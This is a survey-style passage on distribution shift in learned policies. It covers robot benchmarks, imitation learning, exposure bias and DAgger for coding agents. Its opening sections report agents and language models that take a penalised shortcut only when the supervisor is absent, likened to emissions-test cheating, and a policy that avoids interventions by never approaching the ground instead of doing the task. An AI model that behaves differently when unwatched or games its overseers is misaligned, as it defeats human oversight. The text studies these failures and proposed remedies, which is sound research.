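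An agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised is doing what its reward encourages, not failing to generalise. Half of the training runs were unsupervised, so if the supervisor leaves for good, those situations only become twice as common (a density ratio of 2). The agents in the lava world lost reward when the map changed, whereas this agent earns the maximum in every unsupervised run. Further training would only make it take the shortcut more reliably. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem, because the visible reward differs from what the designers want. In a robustness problem, such as the lava world, the two are the same. They suggest giving specification problems higher priority, because an agent can earn more reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

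The test can seem unfair. If a car park charges only on weekdays, parking there free on a Sunday isn't wrong, and nothing in the visible reward indicates that the yellow tile is a different case. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that real designers also leave things out of their rewards, and that the test shows the consequences. They compare the situation to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

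They also suggest two remedies, which they did not test. The first is to inspect runs at random, so that the agent cannot tell whether the supervisor is present. If the supervisor is present with probability p, the shortcut earns 47 − 30p on average. This is less than the long path's 41 once p exceeds 0.2, so on this grid it would be enough to inspect slightly more than one run in five. The second is to penalise the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much the actions reveal about whether the supervisor is there. Switching earns only 3 points more per run than always taking the long path, so a modest penalty would remove the advantage. But an agent that always takes the shortcut also avoids the penalty. If the supervisor is present in only 10 per cent of runs, that policy earns 44 visible points on average, compared with 41 for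 the long path.

### Language models on the same grid

Gallego repeated the task in April 2026 with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models received a text description of the grid that did not mention safety, and wrote a full list of moves for each run. Their weights never changed. Some agents kept a fixed instruction to navigate efficiently. Others completed three rounds of three runs and rewrote their instructions after each round. Gallego repeated every condition three times.

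Unlike the reinforcement learners, neither model switched paths when given the fixed instruction. Claude's median visible score was 37 and its true score was 17 in every repetition. It therefore took the shortcut in every run, with or without the supervisor, since one supervised and two unsupervised shortcuts average (17 + 47 + 47)/3 = 37. Gemini's true score was also 17 throughout. Both models took the shortest path because they were instructed to, not because they had learned to exploit the supervisor's absence.

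When agents revised their instructions using only visible rewards, Claude's true score stayed at 17, while Gemini's median rose to 41. Gallego concludes from the wider set of tasks that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe, but Gemini's result here suggests the opposite. The comparison was slightly unfair to these agents because their feedback always included the line "No safety warnings", even after a dangerous move.

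A third group received a one-bit warning whenever a move was dangerous. With these warnings, Gemini scored 41 in all three repetitions. Gallego's text gives 41 for Claude too, but the results table shows a median of 25 and a range from 17 to 41. One reason for the lower scores may be that a warning appeared only when the true score was lower than the visible one, which happened only when the supervisor was absent. An agent that took the shortcut across the tile under supervision lost 30 visible points but got no warning, so it could still finish the round without one. When Gallego added false warnings to 20 per cent or more of the harmless steps, Claude's true score fell from 41 to 17, the steepest drop in any of the five gridworlds tested.

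The successful agents wrote themselves a rule never to enter the tile, whatever the reward. The rule does not mention the supervisor, so it should still hold after the supervisor leaves. But the agents learned it from a monitor that kept watching when the supervisor was away, so the experiment mostly shows what a second supervisor can add.

Gallego also turned the task into an office scenario in which an agent reviews documents, an auditor is present half the time, and skimming three documents at once carries a hidden penalty. With fixed instructions, both models skimmed and had a true score of 15, while those that revised their instructions reached 39 even without warnings. But skimming earned only 27 visible points, against 39 for careful work, so the agents had nothing to gain by skimming while the auditor was away.

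### Avoiding interventions without learning the task

A supervisor who only steps in to prevent mistakes may never convey what the task is. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied this problem with a simulated supervisor who can only press an emergency stop. They compared two methods that start from a cloned policy and improve it. RLIF, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 for everything else. RIFT, Pronovost and colleagues' own method, uses the same reward but also penalises departures from the cloned policy.

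In one test, the policy had to land a small spacecraft, and the supervisor intervened if the craft descended too fast near the ground. The policy could avoid every intervention either by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. With RLIF it learned to stay off the ground, whereas with RIFT it learned to land.

Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the policy takes action a in state s. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, only one policy avoids all interventions. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, a great many policies do, and most of them may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the weight on any other preference shrinks to zero, RLIF chooses among these policies as if every step were worth nothing, preferring only more random behaviour. RIFT instead maximises the expected value of

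Σₜ γᵗ[−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))]

where π₀ is the cloned policy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy departs from it, and γ gives later steps slightly less weight. With a small ω, the policy avoids interventions first and otherwise acts much like the clone.

RIFT's knowledge of the task therefore comes from the clone. Pronovost and colleagues checked this by replacing the clone with a policy that had learned only to avoid interventions. This policy landed successfully in nearly half of runs, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

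In Pronovost and colleagues' main tests, the supervisor intervened when an action was worth much less than the best one available. They then removed the supervisor and scored the policies in the same environment. In one set of lander tests, RLIF succeeded in 62 per cent of runs and RIFT in 99 per cent. When each intervention came 64 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell to 2 per cent because it could no longer link the intervention to the action that caused it, but RIFT stayed at 99 per cent. RIFT also succeeded in 95 per cent of runs after training with a supervisor who missed 99 per cent of the moments that called for intervention. False alarms did more damage because they ended good runs early. At the highest false-alarm rate tested, RIFT's success rate fell to 61 per cent, about the same as RLIF's 59 per cent.

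The way the learner records an emergency stop affects what it learns. If it treats the stop as the true end of the run, it counts no rewards after it. Pronovost and colleagues found that this taught the learner to avoid stops even without a penalty, and its success rate collapsed. They instead had the learner estimate what the state after the stop would have been worth if the run had continued. This suits a policy that will later run with nobody to stop it.

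The hovering craft behaved the same with and without its supervisor, so removing the supervisor did not cause its failure. But anyone judging it by its number of interventions would have considered it ready to work alone. RIFT does better as long as the clone has already learned something useful about the task, but its policies sometimes crashed into the ground when the supervisor's rule covered only horizontal movement. These tests used no human supervisors, and the lander trained for 2.5 million steps, far more than a person could watch.

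### A guide who leaves during the task

A supervisor can also show an agent what to do and then leave before the run is over. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the Cultural General Intelligence Team trained agents this way, with a guide as the supervisor. The agents had to visit coloured spheres in simulated 3D landscapes in a secret order, which changed from run to run. The guide knew the order and followed it. Agents gained 1 point for each correct sphere and lost 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, an agent that picked an order at random had a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

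The agents' network weights stayed fixed during the tests, so anything they learned from the guide had to stay in the network's short-term memory. The team measured this with

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the guide's score and the A terms are the agent's scores when the guide stays for the whole run, never appears, or leaves halfway. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores E, 0 and E/2, which gives a CT of 0.75. If it also remembers the order perfectly after the guide leaves, its CT is 1. On four-sphere tasks in open terrain, which the agents had not trained on and where recordings of a human served as the guide, CT reached 0.85.

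Agents could continue after the guide had gone only if it had disappeared and reappeared at random during training. Agents trained this way kept up a good score for several stretches of 900 steps, although their training runs had lasted only 1,800 steps in total.

A low CT can also mean that an agent no longer needs its guide. In one small, flat world, agents first learned to follow, then to remember, and eventually to find the right order by trial and error. Their CT then fell back towards 0 while their scores kept rising. When the training worlds grew steadily larger and harder, the agents did not reach this last stage within the length of training used, and they remained dependent on a guide.

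The agents also copied mistakes, so if the guide visited the spheres in a wrong order and then left, the agent kept repeating that order. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the same kind of agent had a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following it and accumulating penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. It would have done better without this partner, since standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

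The designers had rewarded the agent only for visiting the spheres in the correct order. But the guides in training always knew that order, so following the guide earned the same reward as seeking out the right spheres, much as going right earned the same reward as getting the coin in CoinRun. Unlike the agents that took the shortcut when alone, the follower lost reward it could observe. An agent that had learned the intended goal would have started exploring after the first penalty. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it just got stuck near the top of the map.

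### Calling the supervisor back

If a supervisor remains within reach, the policy needs a rule for when to ask for help. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, compared four such rules, all based on DAgger:

- EnsembleDAgger asks when several separately trained policies disagree and a classifier also predicts that the expert would act differently.
- SafeDAgger relies on the classifier alone.
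- LazyDAgger hands over in a similar way but takes back control only when the learner's action is very close to the expert's.
- ConformalDAgger, the new method, draws an interval around each predicted action and asks more often as the interval widens.

ConformalDAgger adjusts the interval whenever the expert supplies an action. If qₜ is the distance from the prediction to the edge of the interval, then

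qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/p)(errₜ − α)

Here errₜ is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it falls inside (a hit), α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving an answer at that step. With a target of 10 per cent, each miss widens the interval by 0.9 units and each hit narrows it by 0.1, so the changes cancel out when one answer in ten is a miss. Dividing by p gives more weight to answers that were less likely to be received.

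In the simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to the place its expert preferred. The expert stepped in at a random 20 per cent of moments, in addition to answering the robot's queries. When the expert switched to a new goal, ConformalDAgger's intervention rate rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent within the same episode, while EnsembleDAgger's stayed near 30 per cent. With the extra labels, ConformalDAgger learned the new goal faster. It also needed fewer interventions than LazyDAgger.

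When the robot instead started from a new position, ConformalDAgger did only about as well as the other methods. This difference makes sense because separately trained policies may disagree when the position is unfamiliar, but if only the expert's goal changes, the robot's inputs stay the same and all the policies may confidently head for the old goal. Rules that abstain when candidate policies disagree, including the one with theoretical guarantees, have the same weakness, because only an answer from the expert reveals the change.

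ConformalDAgger therefore depends on continued answers from the expert. Without them, the interval keeps its width, however wrong the policy has become. Its theoretical guarantee also concerns the long run. If the expert answers at every step and γ is fixed at a tenth of the largest possible error, the theorem guarantees only that the miss rate after 100 steps, the longest run in the simulation, is within 11 percentage points of the target. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful in practice.

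A learned policy can keep requesting help that it doesn't need. In another test from *Goal Misgeneralization*, the language model Gopher was given ten example dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still output a question first, such as what the value of 6 was.

### Changing the supervisor and the environment together

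None of these studies fully separates the effect of losing the supervisor from the effect of a new environment. That would require scoring the same policy in both the old and the new environment, each with and without the supervisor. Leike, Gallego and Pronovost and their colleagues kept the environment the same. Zhao and colleagues changed the expert in some tests and the starting position in others, but never both at once.

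*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* comes closest to testing this. The team placed agents in worlds with rougher terrain and denser obstacles, some up to 20 per cent beyond the training range, and removed the guide after 900 of 1,800 steps. They then divided the agent's score for the whole run by the guide's score for the first half. An agent that only followed the guide would get a ratio of 1, and one that also remembered the route perfectly would get 2. Agents followed and remembered well in most worlds, including some outside the training range. But when both terrain and obstacles were well beyond that range, the ratio fell below 1. The agents still followed almost perfectly while the guide was there but could not remember the route afterwards.

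The two changes together therefore did more harm than expected from their separate effects. Agents coped when the guide left in familiar worlds and when it stayed in the hardest worlds, but not when it left in the hardest worlds. A test that kept the guide in place would have missed most of the problem. The exact size of this effect is unclear because the score combines the two halves of the run. The agents may also have had less to remember in the harder worlds, because a full circuit takes longer in difficult terrain and the guide may have completed fewer circuits before leaving.

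## Robot benchmarks with controlled disturbances

Most of the policies in recent robot benchmarks are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Engineers usually build one by taking a network already trained on images and text, training it on large collections of robot recordings, and then fine-tuning it on a few demonstrations of the task it will perform (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*). The training is mostly behaviour cloning, so the supervisor is whoever operated the robot for the recordings, who takes no part in the tests. Some newer policies, called world-action models, also learn to predict how the scene will change as the robot moves.

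LIBERO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Teams usually train and test on 40 of them, such as putting a can of soup in a basket or placing two coffee pots on a stove. The test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations, so the scores, which now often exceed 95 per cent, measure nominal performance.

### Seven kinds of disturbance

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores drop when the scene changes. They varied the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the noise in the images. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. Their benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus*, has 10,030 disturbed variants of the original tasks.

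The table compares two early results from Fei and colleagues, for the vision-language-action models π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, with three from 2026. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the published ABot-M0 design themselves and tested it. The other two results come from *E0.5* (2026), by X-Era AI Lab, and *ΔWAM* (2026), which both introduce world-action models. None of the five policies trained on the disturbed variants. All figures are success rates in per cent.

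| Disturbance | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Ma and colleagues | *E0.5* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LIBERO) | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera position | 13.8 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 84.4 | 60.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 60.8 | 83.7 | 96.2 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 58.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 96.4 |
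| Background textures | 81.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 86.8 |
| All variants | 53.6 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 82.8 |

*ΔWAM* reports an overall score of 87.8 per cent, but its seven category scores average about 82.8 per cent when weighted by the category sizes that Ma and colleagues list. The best overall score here is the 88.8 per cent in *E0.5*.

Policies improved greatly within a year, but several still struggle with changes to camera position, starting pose and object layout. These are the three lowest-scoring categories for both E0.5 and the policy from Ma and colleagues. ΔWAM copes very well with a new starting pose but fails about two times in five when the camera or the objects move. All three disturbances alter the geometry of the task, whereas new lighting or a new tablecloth does not. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, because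 its close-up view changes little. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs.

The E0.5 policy is built on a network that first learned to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images. During training, it also had to predict the depth of every visible point at the end of each movement. On RoboTwin, a separate set of tasks for two-armed robots, training on this prediction raised a small version's success rate in randomly altered scenes from 16 to 29 per cent. Training it to reconstruct the current scene instead made almost no difference in those scenes.

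### Instructions that policies ignore

Rewording the instruction did fairly little harm to many of the early policies. Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies were not using the instruction at all, so they tested them with a blank one. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the group of tasks that vary the object, and got clearly worse only on the longest tasks.

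A further test replaced the instruction to pick up the alphabet soup with one to pick up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to reach for the soup. If the arrangement of the objects is enough to identify the task in training, a policy can succeed without learning what the words mean. The same ambiguity led the CoinRun agents to run past the coin. A test that only rewords the instruction cannot detect this problem, because a policy that ignores language will appear fully robust to the rewording.

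Tsagkas and colleagues found a similar weakness on a real robot arm. They trained three policies, two with existing designs and one with their own, to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. All three did both tasks almost perfectly. When the instruction was to rotate the banana, the two existing designs failed, although their training had included both the rotation and the banana. The team's own design, which handles the object's location and the skill in separate steps, reliably transferred the skill.

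### Changes before and during a run

LIBERO-Plus makes every change before the robot starts to move. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes during the run, such as moving the target as the gripper approaches it or dropping an object on the way. It has 22 changes made before the run and 20 made during it. The changes affect the scene, the images, the robot, the timing of its commands and the instruction. Its designers reviewed every disturbed task six times to check that the robot could still complete it, so a failure normally reflects a weakness in the policy rather than an impossible task.

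The benchmark reserves eight LIBERO tasks for testing, two from each group. Seventeen policies were tested in their published form and may well have already learned the ordinary versions of these tasks. Their success rates without disturbances ranged from 63.8 to 98.5 per cent. With changes made before the run, the rates fell to between 33.9 and 71.2 per cent, an average loss of 32.1 points. With changes made during the run, they fell to between 35.3 and 81.8 per cent, an average loss of 26.5 points. The table shows eight of the policies.

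| Policy | Undisturbed | Changed before the run | Changed during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* concludes that success without disturbances does not necessarily predict robustness, and cites FastWAM, which beats π0.5 without disturbances but loses to it with them. Over all 17 policies, however, the rankings with and without disturbances are similar. Their rank correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.77 for changes before the run and 0.93 for changes during it. Policies that do poorly on the ordinary tasks also do poorly on the disturbed ones. Scores without disturbances are much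 less useful for choosing among the best policies, because the top five differ by only 1.4 points on the ordinary tasks but by 15.3 points when something changes before the run.

The averages also hide large differences between disturbances. When an obstacle appeared in the robot's path, LingBot-VA got past it in 92.5 per cent of runs, and no other policy did so in more than 23 per cent. But LingBot-VA almost never recovered an object it had dropped, while π0.5 did so about two-thirds of the time. Changing the timing of the robot's control loop, for example by adding a fixed delay, reduced the success rates of 15 of the 17 policies to 5 per cent or less.

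The same kind of change can affect a policy differently depending on whether it happens before or during a run. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs when the container or plate was in a new place from the start, but in only 29.2 per cent when it moved midway. With camera changes, it succeeded in only 6.3 per cent of runs when the change came before the start, but in 60.8 per cent when it came during the run. One likely reason is that some of the camera movements during a run were brief.

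### When new images make things worse

A policy can react to a change during the run only if it makes use of the new camera images. To test this, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared ordinary runs with runs in which the image froze just before the disturbance and stayed frozen for about an eighth of the usual run. Let S₁ be the success rate with the disturbance and S₀ the rate without it. The benefit of live images under disturbance, compared with their normal benefit, is then

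G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

A negative G means that live images help less than they do in undisturbed runs, though they may still help. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4 per cent of runs with live images and in none with frozen ones. Without the disturbance, the figures were 97.1 and 45.6 per cent. G is therefore 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1 points. Part of this negative value is a floor effect, because a policy that nearly always fails has little room to benefit from live images. Averaged over all the disturbances, G was negative for all five policies tested, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT.

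After a new obstacle appeared, Cosmos Policy's raw success rate was 9 per cent with live images and 50 per cent with frozen ones. For π0.5, the rates were 21 and 41 per cent. The unfamiliar view probably disrupted these policies more than the obstacle did. When the robot dropped an object, however, π0.5 succeeded in 65 per cent of runs with live images and 19 per cent with frozen ones, so it can use new images to adjust its actions in some situations.

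Another test supports this explanation. After the disturbance, the experimenters replayed the movements from an undisturbed run instead of letting the policy continue. When the camera had moved, this blind replay succeeded in 98.8 per cent of runs for π0.5, because nothing on the table had changed. The policy succeeded in only 16.3 per cent. Its drop in success therefore came entirely from how it responded to a different picture of the same scene. As expected, replay was useless when the target had moved.

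Most of these policies use action chunking, which means they carry out a sequence of actions between observations. Shortening the chunks made the policies observe more often but did not solve the problem. Average success on five difficult disturbances was 21.6 per cent with full-length chunks, 24.1 per cent at half length and 19.2 per cent at an eighth.

Pausing the robot after the disturbance seemed far more effective. It raised the average success of four policies by 19 to 28 points, though it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. The result is hard to interpret because π0.5, with a pause, succeeded in 94 per cent of runs in which the target moved, compared with 73 per cent when the target was in a new place from the start. Waiting cannot make a displaced target easier to find, so the pause may have cancelled the disturbance or lasted until it was over.

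### Several disturbances at once

Real environments seldom change in only one way. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of disturbances, running it 2,000 times for each pair. Let s₀ be the success rate without disturbances, s₁ and s₂ the rates with each disturbance alone, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If the two act independently, each should remove the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, so s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀. For example, if the success rate is 100 per cent without disturbances, 80 per cent with the first and 60 per cent with the second, it should be 48 per cent with both. The measured rates were consistently lower than this formula predicts, so each disturbance removed a larger share of successes when the other was present.

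*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports some much larger effects. One disturbance changes the shape of an object or its container and the position from which the robot must insert the object, and another changes an object's colour. Five policies succeeded in 70 to 88 per cent of runs with the first disturbance and 87 to 99 per cent with the second, but in only 9 to 13 per cent with both. If the two effects had been independent, π0.5 would have succeeded in about 69 per cent of runs with both.

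This collapse may be partly due to the test itself. Very different policies all scored close to 12.5 per cent, the score of a policy that always completes one task in eight and never the others. Results for other combinations also suggest that the single and combined tests used different settings. With an object blocking the destination, the five policies succeeded in roughly 15 to 21 per cent of runs. When the robot's joints were displaced as well, they succeeded in 60 to 81 per cent, though an added difficulty should hardly improve performance. Fei and colleagues' smaller but consistent losses are therefore better evidence that robustness to single changes does not guarantee robustness to combined changes.

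### Training on the disturbances

Both benchmarks also supply demonstrations with disturbances. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 such demonstrations, and its score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the robot started in a new pose.

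*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a policy with the same training, but the improvement does not carry over to this benchmark. The policy scored 59.2 per cent with changes before the run and 63.8 per cent with changes during it, compared with 59.3 and 64.3 per cent for the version without the extra training. When the camera was in a new fixed position, it succeeded in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with 92.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. The two camera tests differ, since LIBERO-Plus moves only the main camera and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* may also shift others. Still, the extra training evidently taught the policy to handle the camera movements in LIBERO-Plus rather than camera movements in general.

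A second experiment tested whether robustness transfers to other tasks. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 disturbed demonstrations from training tasks, mixed with 800 ordinary ones, and tested it on the eight reserved tasks with the same five kinds of disturbance. Average success rose from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent. About two thirds of this gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent. Success under the other four kinds rose by about 9 points on average, and reached only 20.8 per cent with a changed camera. The ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight in the test, so the policy had to combine a familiar task with a familiar disturbance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the policy would handle disturbances that are missing from the training data.

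Using a benchmark to choose between designs can also raise scores, even without any training on its disturbances. *ΔWAM*, for instance, tested three settings of its method on LIBERO-Plus, obtained scores from 79.0 to 87.8 per cent, and adopted the best setting. The published score is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than the same design would get on new disturbances.

Differences in training may matter even more. *ΔWAM* lists two scores for π0, 53.6 per cent from an earlier evaluation and 69.4 per cent from a rerun, in which success with a moved camera rose from 13.8 to 61.0 per cent. With 10,030 variants, chance alone would move a score by less than half a point, far less than the gap between these two. A difference of a few points between policies from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one design is more robust. Ma and colleagues' 80.0 per cent is reassuringly close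 to the 80.5 per cent that others report for ABot-M0.

### A compressed policy that never finished the task

A policy can also fail in a new setting after a mild change to the policy itself. Jia (2026) studied one such case in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*. The supervisor, or teacher, was Octo-Base, a 12-layer robot policy. The student, an 8-layer copy with 86 per cent of the teacher's parameters, learned to imitate the teacher's internal signals and the actions in a large collection of robot recordings.

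On 600 held-out recordings, the student predicted the gripper's movements 99.6 per cent as accurately as the teacher and matched the teacher in predicting the arm's direction. Jia then had both policies control a simulated arm to put an aubergine in a basket. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 runs and the student in none. In 24 runs that Jia examined more closely, the student moved the aubergine 18 times and grasped it 11 times, but never got it to the basket. The teacher moved it 20 times and grasped it 20 times. Testing on the recordings could not reveal the student's failure because they contained no shifts caused by the student's own actions.

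During these runs the student's commands pointed slightly too far down, mostly late in the run. Jia tried several remedies:

- Further training on the original data produced no success in 24 runs after 5,000 steps, or in 36 runs after 10,000.
- Additional recordings from a related real-robot dataset made the student's actions more like the teacher's on average, but it still failed all 24 runs.
- A constant upward correction, at six different strengths, never produced more than one success in 36 runs.
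- A rule that limited downward commands after the gripper closed left the student with at most two successes in 36 runs.

The remedy that worked was to replace half of the training data with 324 successful runs by the teacher in the same simulator. Jia kept everything else the same, including the number of training steps. On layouts absent from these runs, the student then succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts and the teacher in 17. A control trained for the same number of steps without the new runs still failed. The smaller network could therefore represent a policy as good as the teacher's for this task.

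Unlike DAgger, this repair did not require labels for the states the student had reached by mistake. It is still unclear why it worked, because the new data differed from the old in several ways: they came from the deployment setting, looked like the simulator, contained only successes and followed the teacher's choices. Jia thinks the most plausible explanation is missing coverage of the states the student reaches, but did not test these differences separately. The case also involves only one task and one kind of policy.

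### Mild and severe shift in a simulator

As on ALVINN's dirt road, how severe these shifts are depends on the training data, not on how drastic they look. A person wouldn't notice the camera moving by a few degrees, but the shift is severe for a policy whose demonstrations all came from one camera position. New lighting can look dramatic but do little harm.

*E0.5* reports that FastWAM, trained only on ordinary RoboTwin scenes, succeeded in 77.8 per cent of runs in ordinary scenes but in 1.9 per cent in randomly altered ones. *ΔWAM* lists 91.9 and 91.8 per cent for the same design, probably because that version had trained on altered scenes too. If so, the same test was a severe shift for the first version but hardly a shift for the second.

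A policy that scores high on one set of disturbances can still fail on others. The policy from *E0.5* succeeded in 55.4 per cent of runs on LIBERO-PRO, an older benchmark from 2025 with a different set of changes. Its success rate was 94.4 per cent when the instruction was reworded, but only 23.1 per cent when objects changed position and 22.2 per cent when the task changed. It had scored 85.6 per cent for object layout on LIBERO-Plus, so disturbances with similar names can differ greatly in difficulty.

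The simulators leave out much of what can go wrong in contact with real objects. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary mass, friction or stiffness, and it represents a dropped object by placing it within reach instead of simulating the fall. Its tests of dynamics shift consist mainly of delays and faulty commands. The scoring also counts every failure equally, whether the robot stops short of the bowl or knocks it off the table, and gives a policy no credit for stopping when it cannot continue safely.

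## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, describe this in terms of imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The policy is the network, which gives every possible next token a probability. In training, it learns to predict each token of a human-written text from the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, and the supervisors are the people who wrote the text.

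An agent is a language model that can issue commands, for example to open a file or search an online shop. A program carries out each command and adds the result to the text. An action is usually a whole turn, made up of some reasoning and a command, and the state is the history of turns and results. Engineers often train a small model (the student) on transcripts of a larger model (the teacher) doing similar tasks. This supervised fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, because the student learns only from states that the teacher reached.

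### Exposure bias

A language model is trained to continue human-written text, but when it generates text, it continues its own words. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It is a self-induced shift, and the bounds for cloned drivers apply. If ε is the average error per token on human-written text, the total error over T tokens lies between Tε, if errors do not accumulate, and T²ε.

Arora and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Human authors can't supply a probability for every possible next word, so the researchers used a copy of GPT-2, trained further on the test corpus, as the supervisor. The original model received the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages and continued each to at most 512 tokens. Its accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length but stayed far below the upper bound, which was several hundred times Tε.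 The total was about 61 per cent above Tε when the model always chose the most probable token, and about 39 per cent above when it drew tokens at random from its own probabilities.

The length of a text can by itself also reduce accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated this effect from the effect of the model's own mistakes. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if its previous total was wrong. If every turn had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

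The experimenters then edited the record of the models' earlier turns. Even when all 99 earlier turns were correct, models were less accurate than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the experimenters inserted more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible, but earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason in writing before they answer. Written reasoning may not protect against every kind of mistake. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a study of conversations in which models that went wrong did not recover.

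### DAgger for coding agents

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software using DAgger's method of labelling the states the learner reaches. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Each task included a real code repository, a description of a fault and tests that the repaired program had to pass. The agents could take up to 100 turns to search the files, edit them and submit a repair.

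At each turn in training, a random draw decided whether the teacher's or the student's action took effect. As in the original DAgger, the teacher labelled every state. The teacher played 100 per cent of the turns in the first of five rounds, 80 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the last three. In a second version, the student played the opening turns alone and the teacher finished the run.

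The table shows what percentage of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, each student solved on its own. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone during training and the teacher scores what it writes.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's transcripts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
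| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Teacher and student turns mixed | 27.3 | 29.8 |

With the smaller student, mixed turns beat on-policy distillation by 18 tasks. Chance could produce a gap of that size, although the larger student shows a similar one. The leads over plain fine-tuning, 4.4 and 6.4 points, are more convincing. A large part of what plain fine-tuning taught was to submit a repair. The untrained 4B model did so in 52 per cent of tasks, and the fine-tuned one in 98 per cent. The reinforcement learner had only 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, so its low score is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

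Li and colleagues also measured the 4B student's distance from its teacher in the states the student reached alone. The student attempted 100 tasks, and they averaged the logarithm of its probability divided by the teacher's over all the tokens it wrote. A value of 0.10 means that the student typically assigned its own tokens a probability about 11 per cent higher than the teacher did. Under plain fine-tuning, the distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With either mixed method, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The linear bound of Ross and colleagues requires a low error in these states, so this is unusually direct evidence that labels in the learner's states reduce self-induced shift.

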